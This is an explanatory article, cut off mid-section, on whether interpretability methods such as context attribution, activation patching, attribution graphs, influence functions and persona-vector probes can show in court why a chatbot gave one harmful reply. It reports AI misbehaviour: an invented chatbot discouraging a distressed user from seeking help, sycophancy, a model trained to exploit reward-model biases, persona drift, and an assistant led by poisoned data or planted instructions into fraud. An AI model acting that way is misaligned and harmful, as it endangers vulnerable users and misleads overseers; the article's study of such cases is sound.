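# Can interpretability show in court why a chatbot produced one harmful conversation?

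## What has to be explained when one conversation is blamed for harm

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network gets from its input to its output, usually by examining the numbers inside the network. Most of this research concerns how models work in general, but a lawsuit can raise the much narrower question of why a model gave particular replies in one conversation. When someone comes to harm after talking with a chatbot, that person or their family may claim that its replies were a cause. Plaintiffs allege this against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in twelve cases that a San Francisco court coordinated in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A transcript records the replies but not why the model produced them. A court may want to know the reason because it could connect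 the replies to something the developer did, or to something else.

A claim of this kind has three links:

1. The developer made some choice, in training or in product design, that gave the model a tendency to produce a certain sort of reply.
2. The model, with that tendency and with everything it had in front of it at the time, produced these particular words.
3. The words led a person to act, or to refrain from acting.

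The claim fails if any one of these steps fails. For example, a developer may have released a model that agrees with its users far too readily, but the reply at issue may have had another cause. Or a bad design choice may plainly have caused the reply, but the person would have done the same thing without the reply.

Interpretability bears on only the first two links. The step from words to act depends on a human mind, which nobody can rerun, and the evidence about it is of a familiar kind, such as what the person told friends, a medical history, or a psychiatrist's opinion. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the interpretability field, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out that researchers can change something inside a neural network and watch what follows in a way that they cannot with a brain.

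### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before producing each token, it processes its context, which includes the system prompt (standing instructions from the company that runs the service, which the user does not normally see), any memories stored from earlier conversations, all the messages so far, and any part of the reply already written. The model uses its weights, the numbers set during training, to compute from this context a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the context. This process repeats until the software draws a marker that ends the reply.

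A toy example helps distinguish the two stages. Suppose a user asks, "Should I call my sister tonight?" and the reply is limited to two tokens, each a single word. The model gives the first token a 0.8 probability of being "Please" and a 0.2 probability of being "Don't". After "Please", the second token is "do" with probability 0.9 or "wait" with probability 0.1. After "Don't", it is "call" with probability 0.7 or "hesitate" with probability 0.3. Multiplying a reply's two token probabilities gives the probability of that reply.

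| Reply | First token | Second token | Probability of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please do | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Please wait | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Don't call | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Don't hesitate | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

The network computes probabilities, and the reply on the user's screen is one draw from them. If the user received "Don't call", the weights and the context account for the 14 percent chance of that reply, and a sufficiently good explanation of the network could in principle show why the figure was 14 and not 2. But the draw, not the weights or the context, determined that this user got "Don't call" when "Please do" was about five times as likely. How surprising the reply seems also depends on the point at which an expert examines the model. Once "Don't" had come up, the discouraging reply had a 70 percent chance, so an expert who examines only the second token will find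 the outcome fairly unsurprising.

For a reply R made of tokens t₁ to tₙ and a context c, the same multiplication reads:

P(R | c) = P(t₁ | c) × P(t₂ | c, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | c, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

This number becomes tiny for replies of ordinary length. If a reply has 150 tokens and each had a probability of 0.8, the chance of that exact text was about three in a quadrillion. Almost any reply would be nearly impossible in that sense, so "why these exact words?" is a poor question for a court. It is more useful to ask about a class of replies, such as those that discourage the user from seeking help. Someone has to decide which replies belong to the class before anyone can measure its probability. In the toy case, that probability is 0.22 if "Please wait" belongs and 0.14 if it does not. Whether it belongs is a matter of judgment, because the chatbot might suggest waiting only because the sister is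 asleep.

An operator can set the software to always choose the most likely token. This removes the random draw, but in practice some variation between runs remains.

### An invented conversation

Suppose that a user in distress opens a chatbot one evening. The user has left on the feature that stores memories across conversations, and one stored note records that they have found counsellors useless. The system prompt calls for the warm tone of a supportive friend. Three weeks earlier, the developer released a new version of the model, trained more heavily on users' ratings of replies. The user and the chatbot exchange sixty messages, or turns. At turn 15, the user writes that they do not want to hear about getting help. At turn 59, they ask whether they should wake a relative or ring a crisis line after all. The chatbot discourages both in its reply at turn 60 (R), saying that other people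 would not understand and that the user does not need anybody else tonight. The user contacts no one and comes to harm.

There are at least five candidates for the cause of R.

- The memory feature placed the note about counsellors in the context, and R may have followed from it.
- The user's own message at turn 15 asked for something close to what R delivered.
- The system prompt, with its supportive friend, may have made agreement more likely than contradiction.
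- The training change may have taught the model that people rate agreeable replies highly.
- Chance may have done most of the work. If a discouraging reply had a probability of one in two hundred at turn 60, then R was a rare draw from a model that would nearly always have answered differently.

More than one of these causes may apply to the same reply. The training change might matter only when a note like the one about counsellors is present, in which case both were needed. Or the note and the message at turn 15 might each have been enough alone. Chance plays a part in every sampled reply, but its influence depends on how likely the other causes had already made that reply. Only some of the causes are acts of a company. The developer designed the memory feature and ran the training, and the service's operator wrote the system prompt, but the user wrote the message at turn 15.

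*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), which proposes how to investigate AI systems after an incident, describes a similar case. A financial firm's assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product and then triggers an unauthorized transaction. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the store of documents the assistant consults, malicious instructions hidden in its input, a model update, or a weak check on which transactions it may carry out. The paper mainly argues that the conclusions an investigator can defend depend on what the investigator can access. Someone with the weights and the training data can test whether the training was at fault. A firm that deploys another company's model has the logs and the system prompt, and can replay the parts it controls. An outsider with only inputs and outputs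 has to infer the cause from the system's behaviour or from a substitute model, with much less confidence.

A similar division applies to the invented conversation. A family's expert who starts with a transcript and a public chatbot can try deleting turn 15 and asking again. To test the training change, the expert would also want the old and new weights, which the developer holds. Some of the evidence may no longer exist. The most short-lived items that Dehghantanha and Homayoun list include the network's internal numbers during processing and the assembled context, which services seldom keep. A transcript that leaves out the inserted memories is an incomplete record of what the model processed before it produced R.

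### What counts as a cause in law

The oldest test is the but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the event would not have happened without it. California's courts use a somewhat wider test. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), the state's standard instruction for civil juries, defines a substantial factor as one that "a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm". The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. An optional last sentence restores the but-for test by excluding conduct if the same harm would have occurred without it. According to the council's notes, this exclusion ordinarily applies, and omitting the sentence may be an error in some cases. The council cites Soule v. General Motors, among other decisions. In that case, a driver's ankles broke in a crash, and the manufacturer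 had evidence that they would have broken whether or not the car was defective. The California Supreme Court held that the jury should have received a specific instruction on that point.

The but-for test has an exception for what lawyers call concurrent independent causes, where two forces operate at once and each would have been sufficient alone. Without the exception, the test would find that neither was a cause, since removing either one changes nothing. Something similar can happen in the invented conversation. If the stored note and turn 15 were each enough to produce R, deleting only one of them would leave R in place, and a careless expert could report that neither mattered.

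The council's notes also explain that "conduct" means the culpable act on which the claim rests, such as negligence or a product defect, and not just any event in the causal chain. An alarm clock's failure to ring, for example, is not the relevant conduct just because it led someone to be at the scene of an accident when she would otherwise have been elsewhere. So evidence that R depended on the stored note helps a plaintiff only if the note was in the context through some fault, such as the developer releasing a memory feature without a safeguard for users in distress. The natural comparison is then with a chatbot that had the safeguard, rather than with no chatbot at all.

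A plaintiff does not have to show that the developer's fault was the main cause. Under CACI No. 431 (Judicial Council of California, July 2026), a defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm cannot avoid responsibility because another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor. The instruction covers negligence, and judges should modify it for product liability claims. The threshold for "substantial" is low. Under a California Supreme Court decision that the Council quotes, a very minor force that does cause harm counts, but an "infinitesimal" or "theoretical" contribution does not. So if the memory feature did contribute to R, the developer cannot defend itself merely by showing that the contribution was small, but it is difficult to establish whether the feature contributed at all.

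The standard of proof in civil cases is a preponderance of the evidence. Jurors in federal courts of the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, are told that this means "more probably true than not true". If the evidence is evenly balanced, California case law requires the judge to direct a verdict for the defendant. *Reference Guide on Medical Testimony* (Wong, Gostin and Cabrera, 2025), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for US judges, reports that most courts have read "reasonable medical certainty", a phrase experts sometimes use in testimony, as the same standard, though it sounds far stricter. A preponderance is a lower standard than many scientists would set for themselves. One California decision describes causation in fact as "incapable of mathematical proof" and leaves jurors to draw on ordinary experience. Ordinary experience is of limited use with neural networks,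 however, and California courts require an expert when the causal question is too complex for it.

Courts also separate general causation, whether something can cause a kind of harm, from specific causation, whether it caused this harm. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) illustrate the distinction with smoking in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, from an earlier edition of the same manual. Studies by Doll and Hill in the 1950s found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of nonsmokers. This helped establish that smoking causes lung cancer, but it does not establish that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer. Green and colleagues place the inference about an individual "beyond the limits of epidemiology", but note that courts have built up a large body of precedent on how to make it.

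Both questions arise about R. The general question is whether a model version can discourage distressed users in long conversations, and a developer's own tests might prove that it can. The specific question is whether this tendency produced R.

### Three ways to investigate a reply

Attribution assigns shares of an output to parts of the input, the network or the training data. For R, it might give a large share to the note about counsellors and almost none to the system prompt.

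Probing uses a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a property such as flattery from the model's activations, the numbers inside the network while it processes a particular text. An expert might use a probe's output to testify that a signal for flattery was strong just before R began.

Counterfactual replay means rerunning a recorded conversation many times with one thing changed and comparing the outputs. Investigators could run turn 60 a thousand times with the stored memories and a thousand times without them, then count the discouraging replies in each batch.

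Researchers disagree about how close any of these methods comes to identifying a cause. Work called "mechanistic interpretability" does not necessarily study causes; Saphra and Wiegreffe find four uses of the phrase, the loosest of which covers the whole field. In the narrowest technical sense, it means finding the causal mechanisms that lead from input to output through the network's intermediate stages, where a causal mechanism is a function that turns some variables into others in a lawlike way. A probe alone does not qualify, because it shows only that activations and a property are correlated. Badly designed probing experiments have even appeared to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network's representations. Replay does intervene on the context, but it falls outside the narrow definition because investigators who use it look only at inputs and outputs.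 A court need not care about the label, and replay may still turn out to be the more useful evidence.

Researchers also did not develop most of these techniques to explain past events. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that interpretability methods usually explain a model's behaviour or individual predictions in general settings, without the custody of evidence and limits on access that come with a specific incident. The cases that researchers understand best are also very small compared with the fifty-nine messages that preceded R. In one standard example from Saphra and Wiegreffe's history, a model receives the five letters ABABA and predicts B. Some components of the network search for an earlier A, and others attend to the letter after it. Under a stricter definition that some researchers now favour, even this is only part of an explanation, because it leaves out how the model recognises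 a repeating pair.

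## The view that tracing the computation shows the cause

On this view, an expert can find the cause of a reply by following the computation that produced it. The argument relies on the fact that someone with a model's weights can read any activation, change it, and compute what the model would have produced instead, which can't be done with a brain. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write that researchers can intervene on a network at any point and as precisely as they like.

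This access makes a causal claim testable. Suppose an expert testifies that the note about counsellors activated an internal representation of distrust, which made a discouraging reply more likely. The other side's expert can suppress that representation and recompute the probability of R. If the probability stays the same, that counts against the first expert's explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi require more than correct predictions, because an explanation can match a model's outputs without matching the steps that produce them. One expert might say that the model flatters anyone in distress, and another that it repeated the gist of the stored note. Both accounts predict R, but the first suggests that the cause lies in training and the second that it lies in the memory feature. Only an account that matches the steps, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatorily faithful, can show which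 cause is the right one.

Researchers know every weight and operation in a network they hold, but they still struggle to explain its behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that interpretability depends on the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise beyond their training data.

### Removing parts of the context

The easiest thing to change is the text that the model processes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, start with a reply that a model has already produced and divide its context into parts, usually sentences. In the invented conversation, the parts could be the stored note, the system prompt and each of the 59 messages. The procedure has five steps:

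1. Keep or drop each part at random, with equal chances, to make a shortened context. Do this perhaps 32 times.
2. For each shortened context, compute the probability that the model gives to the original reply. The model generates nothing new here, since it only has to score words that already exist.
3. Convert each probability p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, which makes them awkward to fit with a straight line.
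4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the parts that remain. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, because a handful of parts usually accounts for a statement.
5. Read each part's weight as its score.

With vᵢ equal to 1 if part i remains and 0 if it does not, the fitted model is:

log-odds of R ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

To check the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring parts of the context and measured how far the log-probability of the reply fell. They used question-answering and summarisation tasks with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Even with only 32 shortened contexts, their scores identified influential sentences better than the simpler methods they compared. They also planted malicious instructions in the context, so they knew the cause of the reply in advance. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than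 95 percent of the time. A stored note that influenced R would be similar to the planted text, though probably much less blatant.

These scores measure how much each part influenced a statement, even if the part doesn't support it. For instance, a part that the model misreads can lead it to a statement the part doesn't justify. Measuring influence suits a lawsuit, where the question is what produced R rather than whether R was reasonable.

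But a high score does not establish a but-for cause. Suppose the model gives one sentence of R a probability of 0.5 when the context contains the note, turn 15 or both, and a probability of 0.01 when it contains neither. Leaving the penalty aside, the best linear fit looks like this:

| Note | Turn 15 | True probability | True log-odds | Log-odds from the linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0.50 | 0 | 1.15 |
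| Kept | Removed | 0.50 | 0 | −1.15 |
| Removed | Kept | 0.50 | 0 | −1.15 |
| Removed | Removed | 0.01 | −4.60 | −3.45 |

An expert who removed one part at a time would find that neither had an effect. Removing parts at random works better, because about a quarter of the shortened contexts lack both parts, and the linear fit gives each part a weight of 2.3. But that weight implies that removing the note alone would cut the odds of the sentence tenfold, when it would actually change nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues find that linear fits are often accurate, and in the example they illustrate, the effects of the two main sentences roughly add up. An expert in court would still have to run the one deletion that matters and report its result.

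The score also depends on R's exact wording. If removing the note makes R a thousand times less likely, the model might now encourage the user to ring someone, or it might still discourage them in different words. Investigators can instead score a single sentence, given the part of the reply before it, but that earlier part may already have determined what the sentence says, as "Don't" did in the toy example.

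Deleting turn 15 leaves the next 44 messages unchanged, and all of them came after the user asked not to hear about help. Any effect turn 15 had through those messages is still in the context, so its score measures only its direct effect on turn 60.

Later work has mostly reduced the computation this kind of attribution requires. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses attention weights, the numbers that govern how much the model draws on each earlier token. A plain average of these weights is an unreliable guide to influence, so the method learns how much to rely on each attention head, one of the many units that compute such weights. It learns this by running deletions on 2,000 training examples. Scoring a new reply then takes less than half the time of one pass through the model, but it requires access to the model's internals. An outside expert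 may have to use a smaller substitute model, and *AttriBoT* (2024) reports that attributions from smaller models are less faithful to the original.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and attribution methods can be applied to this text too. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) scores how the log-probability of each step depends on the steps before it. On five datasets and four reasoning models, its scores were more faithful to the models' behaviour than those of alternative methods. The method relies on linear equations and, by default, deletes one step at a time, so redundant causes would be a problem here too.

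### Swapping one activation

Removing text can show that the note mattered without showing what the network did with it. Activation patching changes the network's internal numbers instead. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, gives a simple example. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers run both prompts, then rerun the Colosseum prompt, overwriting one activation with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If "Paris" becomes more likely, that activation was sufficient to shift the answer. If the answer stays the same, the relevant information was somewhere else. Researchers normally repeat this over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

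Let c be the context that gives the reply of interest, c′ a comparison context, y a token and a(c) the value of the activation when the model processes c. The effect of the swap is:

effect = P(y | c′, with a set to a(c)) − P(y | c′)

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) uses a version of this formula where the inserted value is an average over several runs. For R, c could be the recorded conversation and c′ the same conversation with the note about counsellors replaced by a neutral one. The token y could be the first token where the reply turned discouraging.

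An investigator can also make the reverse swap, putting the comparison value into the original run. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), the formula above tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while the reverse swap tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. These tests can give opposite answers. For example, the note's influence might reach y by two routes through the network, either of which alone raises the probability of y from 0.01 to 0.5. Restoring one route in the comparison run would then have an effect of 0.49, but disabling one in the original run would have no effect, because the other route would keep the probability at 0.5.

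Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the gap between the two scores is an interaction term. Writing Y(c, a(c′)) for the output on context c with the activation taken from c′, the term is:

interaction = Y(c) − Y(c′, a(c)) − Y(c, a(c′)) + Y(c′)

In the example it equals 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.01, or −0.49, which cancels the route's whole effect. Researchers use the disabling test by default, so the usual score would be zero for a route that was enough by itself to produce the behaviour.

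This happens in real networks. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has backup attention heads that take over when researchers disable the heads that normally pick the right name to complete a sentence. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that disabling all 144 heads in the small version of GPT-2 hurt performance on this task less than disabling only the 26 heads that earlier research had linked to it. A patching score doesn't include the law's exception for two causes that were each enough to produce the result, so an expert who reports patching in only one direction could miss a sufficient cause entirely.

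How closely the two tests agree also depends on which prompts are compared. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, both tests ranked the attention heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. With less similar prompts on the name task, the correlation fell to 0.15 in a medium-sized GPT-2. Swapping out a whole stored note is a bigger change than making one word plural, so opposing experts could each run a competent experiment on R and name different parts of the network as the most important.

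### Drawing the steps as a graph

Patching shows where information is in a model, but not what it is about. Attribution graphs are an attempt to name the steps in the model's computation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

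A single artificial neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. The researchers therefore train a replacement model, in which units called features replace the neurons. Only a few features are active at any time, and many of them correspond to something a person can name, such as a word, a place or a sentiment. The replacement for Haiku has 30 million features and is an imperfect copy. On a test set that left out easy tokens, the best replacement for a smaller research model matched the original's most likely next token only half the time.

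For each prompt, the researchers then correct the copy by adding "error nodes", which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce, and by setting the attention patterns to the values the original model computed. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original, though not necessarily by the same mechanism.

The graph's nodes are mainly the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. An edge from a source s to a target t has the strength:

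A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. A feature with an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 2 to its target. Because the researchers have frozen the nonlinear steps in between, the contributions to a feature add up. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes the ones with little influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. People then label the remaining features and group those with similar roles.

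The standard example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised this answer, or it might have reached it by first identifying the state as Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

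Because the graph describes the copy, the researchers tested it on the original model. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model gave the capitals of other states. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This result would be hard to explain unless the model's answer depended on an internal representation of the state.

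Lindsey and colleagues also studied a case closer to R. Researchers had trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores replies during training. One bias favoured adding a rhyme about the task after a poem, which the researchers had never trained the model to do. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature representing these biases that was active in all 100 short test conversations, whatever their subject. When they suppressed this and related features, the probability of the extra rhyme fell from about 48 percent to about 12 percent. If a developer had trained a chatbot to please its raters, a similar experiment might show that this tendency influenced a particular reply.

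The researchers had directly trained the model to have another bias, putting chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The graph showed only a weak contribution from the bias features and a stronger one from a general tendency to mention chocolate whenever food came up. But suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

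The experiment does not quite establish that a minor contributor was a but-for cause, though a lawyer might conclude that it does. The researchers went beyond switching the features off and pushed them to negative values, which creates a situation opposite to the original one. Under the but-for test, a court considers what would have happened without the factor, not with its reverse.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in their checks. They usually change whole groups of features at once, try several ranges of layers, and report the range with the largest effect. Predictions from the corrected copy are reasonably good one layer after a change but get much worse in later layers. These checks support a coarse claim, such as that Texas mattered, far better than a detailed one about how much each feature contributed. There is a separate dispute about whether some other explanation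 would pass the same checks.

Lindsey and colleagues also estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. The published examples come from those successes, and even these graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, says that developers do not understand how models do most of the things they do.

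### From the reply back to the training data

In the reward-model study, researchers could connect the behaviour to training because they knew how the model had been trained, which a plaintiff usually does not know. Training-data attribution is the only tracing method aimed directly at the link between a developer's choices and a model's tendencies.

In principle, an investigator could treat the training data as ContextCite treats the context: drop random parts, retrain the model each time, and see how the probability of R changes. Nobody could afford to retrain a large model that often. Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. They ask how the finished weights, and so the probability of R, would have differed if training had given one document z slightly more weight:

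influence of z on R ≈ −∇log P(R | c)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L(z) is the model's error on the document z, and ∇L(z) is the direction of weight change that would increase that error fastest. The minus sign reverses this direction, since extra training on z would reduce the error. H measures how sharply the total training error curves around the final weights. The sharper the curve, the more the rest of the data limits how far extra training on z would move the weights. The remaining factor converts the shift in the weights into a change in the log-probability of R. A positive result means that more emphasis on z in training would have made R more likely.

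*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) associates influence functions with early interpretability research, which mostly used small and medium-sized models. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied them to large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) and found that the most influential documents for larger models tended to share a theme with the output and not just its wording. But influence dropped to almost nothing when key phrases appeared in the reverse order, which suggests that the models had generalised less than their fluent answers implied.

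A ranked list of documents would be of limited use to the family in the invented case. They allege that the developer trained the new version too heavily on users' ratings, which is a claim about a whole stage of training. The formula estimates the effect of slightly changing the weight of one item. Thousands of ratings might each have a negligible influence on R but together account for it, and adding up their scores would apply the approximation to a much larger change than it is meant for. The calculation also requires both the model's weights and the developer's training data.

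### Long conversations and closed models

Most tracing experiments use very short texts. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which draws attribution graphs for a small Google model as it writes code, skips prompts longer than 550 characters. If the 59 messages before R averaged 300 characters, they would total 17,700 characters, about 32 times that limit. Each graph also covers only one token of the output. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a graph for a simple question about an image takes 20 minutes on one high-end processor. At that rate, graphing every token of a 150-token reply would take 50 hours, even if the conversation were as short as that question.

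A developer facing a large claim could pay for that, so the fixed attention patterns are a more serious limitation. Attention is how a model moves information from one part of a text to another. The graphs show what information moved but not why the model drew on that part of the text. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model produced "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the model looked for whatever had followed "Aunt" before. They describe the graphs as "essentially useless" in many such cases. A graph for R might likewise show that information came from the stored note without showing why a note from an earlier conversation influenced the model so much at turn 60.

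Part of what needs explaining about R is also why the model did not encourage the user to ring the crisis line. By default the graphs include only active features, so if something had suppressed a feature for recommending help, the graph would omit that feature. Researchers can look for suppressed features by comparing two similar prompts, but they need some idea of what is missing. Error nodes leave further gaps. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a request written in scrambled letters, they found that almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and they could not follow the refusal back to its source. The same problem could arise with messages from people in distress, who do not always write tidy sentences.

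Work in 2026 has made tracing less work for people. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a language model to group the features, which people previously did by hand. On questions like the one about Dallas, their system recovered the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. They then annotated 1,000 graphs automatically and used another model to select those worth a person's time. *ADAG* (2026) also automates the descriptions and includes harmful medical advice among its test cases, using open models of 8 and 32 billion parameters. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and combines them into graphs of whole sentences, which is a step towards tracing longer texts.

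These advances would help an expert who had many graphs to read. But they do not extend the method to a sixty-turn conversation, and someone would still have to choose which tokens of R to trace.

Access to the model is another obstacle. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software for drawing attribution graphs, but the software works on models whose weights anyone can download. A family suing over a closed model would need the developer's cooperation or a court order to use the software on that model. ContextCite requires less access because it needs only the probability of a given text under each shortened context, but an ordinary chat window does not show those probabilities.

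Because of these gaps, a positive finding deserves more weight than a negative one. If an expert traces part of R to the stored note and an intervention on the actual model version confirms it, a court has some evidence that the note contributed. Finding no sign of a trained tendency to flatter does little to support the developer's case. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method has a significant chance of missing the computation that matters for safety, and that failing to find a problem should change anyone's mind only modestly.

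## The view that the model's internal state shows the cause

Following a computation step by step is slow, and the published examples are far shorter than sixty turns. An expert could instead measure one broad property of the model's internal state, such as flattery, and track it through the conversation. Suppose the flattery reading is low for fourteen turns, climbs after the user asks not to hear about help, and is very high just before the model begins R. Suppose also that when the expert suppresses this state and reruns turn 60, the model nearly always encourages the user to ring someone. On this view, the expert has explained R, because the model was in a flattering state and would have replied differently without it.

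An expert with the same weights and the full context can recompute the state at the end of turn 59, however unlikely R was, because that state comes before the software has drawn any token of R. A jury would also find "flattery" easier to follow than a graph with hundreds of nodes.

### Reading a state and changing it

A probe computes a weighted sum of activations and passes it through a logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

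p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are activations, the w's are the probe's weights (separate from the model's), and b sets how large the sum must be before p passes one half. For a flattery probe, p near 1 means the activations resemble those that accompany flattering replies.

The weights usually come from contrasting examples. In 2025, Chen and colleagues automated this for character traits and called the results persona vectors. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the procedure. Given a short description of a trait, a language model writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring the trait out and one to suppress it. The model under study answers questions under both, and researchers average its activations over the tokens of each reply. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups:

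v = average activation in flattering replies − average activation in contrasting replies

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, followed this protocol with 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction, giving 100 replies per trait. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only coherent replies that clearly showed the intended behaviour.

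For simplicity, suppose a state has two activations instead of thousands. If flattering replies average (3, 1) and the others average (1, 2), then v is (2, −1). An expert can use v as the probe's weights and set b to −2.5, which puts the boundary halfway between the two averages. A state of (3, 1) then gives s = 2.5 and p = 0.92, while (1, 2) gives s = −2.5 and p = 0.08.

Steering adds a multiple of the vector to the activations as the model produces each token:

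a ← a + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. With α = −1, the state (3, 1) becomes (1, 2) and the probe's reading falls from 0.92 to 0.08. The reading falls simply because the expert has subtracted exactly what the probe measures, so the evidence has to come from the text that the model then produces. In an example from Lambert, a model steered towards "evil" gives slightly less ethical advice at α = 0.5 and suggests manipulation and deception at 1.5. Experts also need a control, because a large enough change in any direction might disrupt a reply. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used random and shuffled vectors as controls.

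Without steering, a probe reading shows only a correlation. The user's distress might raise the flattery reading and also, by a separate route, make the model more likely to discourage outside help. The reading would then be high before replies like R even if flattery had no influence on them. Steering can test for this, because suppressing a state that has no influence on the replies should leave them unchanged. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a probe was highly accurate but steering along the same direction did not reliably change behaviour.

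Even successful steering may not address the question in a lawsuit. Joshi and colleagues give the example of changing some activations and finding that a model refuses more often across a set of prompts. That result does not establish that the change would have produced a refusal on one particular prompt where the model complied. They consider claims about a single prompt largely unverifiable without specially controlled data. This may be too pessimistic about R, because an expert with the exact weights can restore the recorded context and steer at turn 60 alone. An average effect over a few hundred test prompts cannot replace that experiment.

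### False alarms

Suppose an expert runs a flattery probe with a 1 percent false-positive rate over the user's history. If the history contains 3,000 harmless messages, the probe will flag about 30 of them. If it also contains five replies that flattery did influence, and the probe catches four, then about 30 of the 34 flagged messages, or 88 percent, are false alarms. On a chart, the flagged messages could look like a steady build-up to R.

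Testing only turn 60 avoids this, unless the expert tries many probes on it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) lists 53 traits for persona vectors, including excessive validation and premature reassurance. If an expert ran a probe for each trait, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of a false positive on a harmless reply, the chance of at least one false positive would be 41 percent. An expert who chooses the probe before seeing any readings is much more credible than one who reports whichever probe gave a positive reading.

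A persona score may also measure its trait only roughly. *Neural Transparency* (2025) compared these scores with how strongly system prompts called for each trait. The prompts explained a little over half of the variation in the sycophancy score and about a third in the hallucination score.

A correct reading can also be uninformative if flattery is common. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found sycophancy in more than 70 percent of the chatbot messages it examined. If the chatbot had already sent forty flattering replies that evening, a high reading before R would not explain why R discouraged the user from seeking help when the earlier replies had not.

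### Drift in long emotional conversations

The published experiment closest to the invented conversation is in *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which studied three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Each model played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answered 1,200 prompts in each role. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when it answers as the default assistant minus its average across the roles it fully adopted. A lower reading on this axis means that the model has drifted further from the default assistant towards some other character.

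In each of four areas, other AI models then played the users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models being tested stayed near the assistant end of the axis in conversations about coding and writing, but all drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

Lu and colleagues tested whether drift goes along with harm by creating 2,750 opening exchanges at different points on the axis and following each with 440 harmful questions. A model's position after the opening had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with its rate of harmful replies, so position accounted for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation in that rate. The role also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful replies than an angel, though both are about equally far from the assistant. Drift seems to make harmful replies possible but not to determine whether they occur.

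They also tested an intervention called activation capping, which sets a minimum τ for the reading along the axis:

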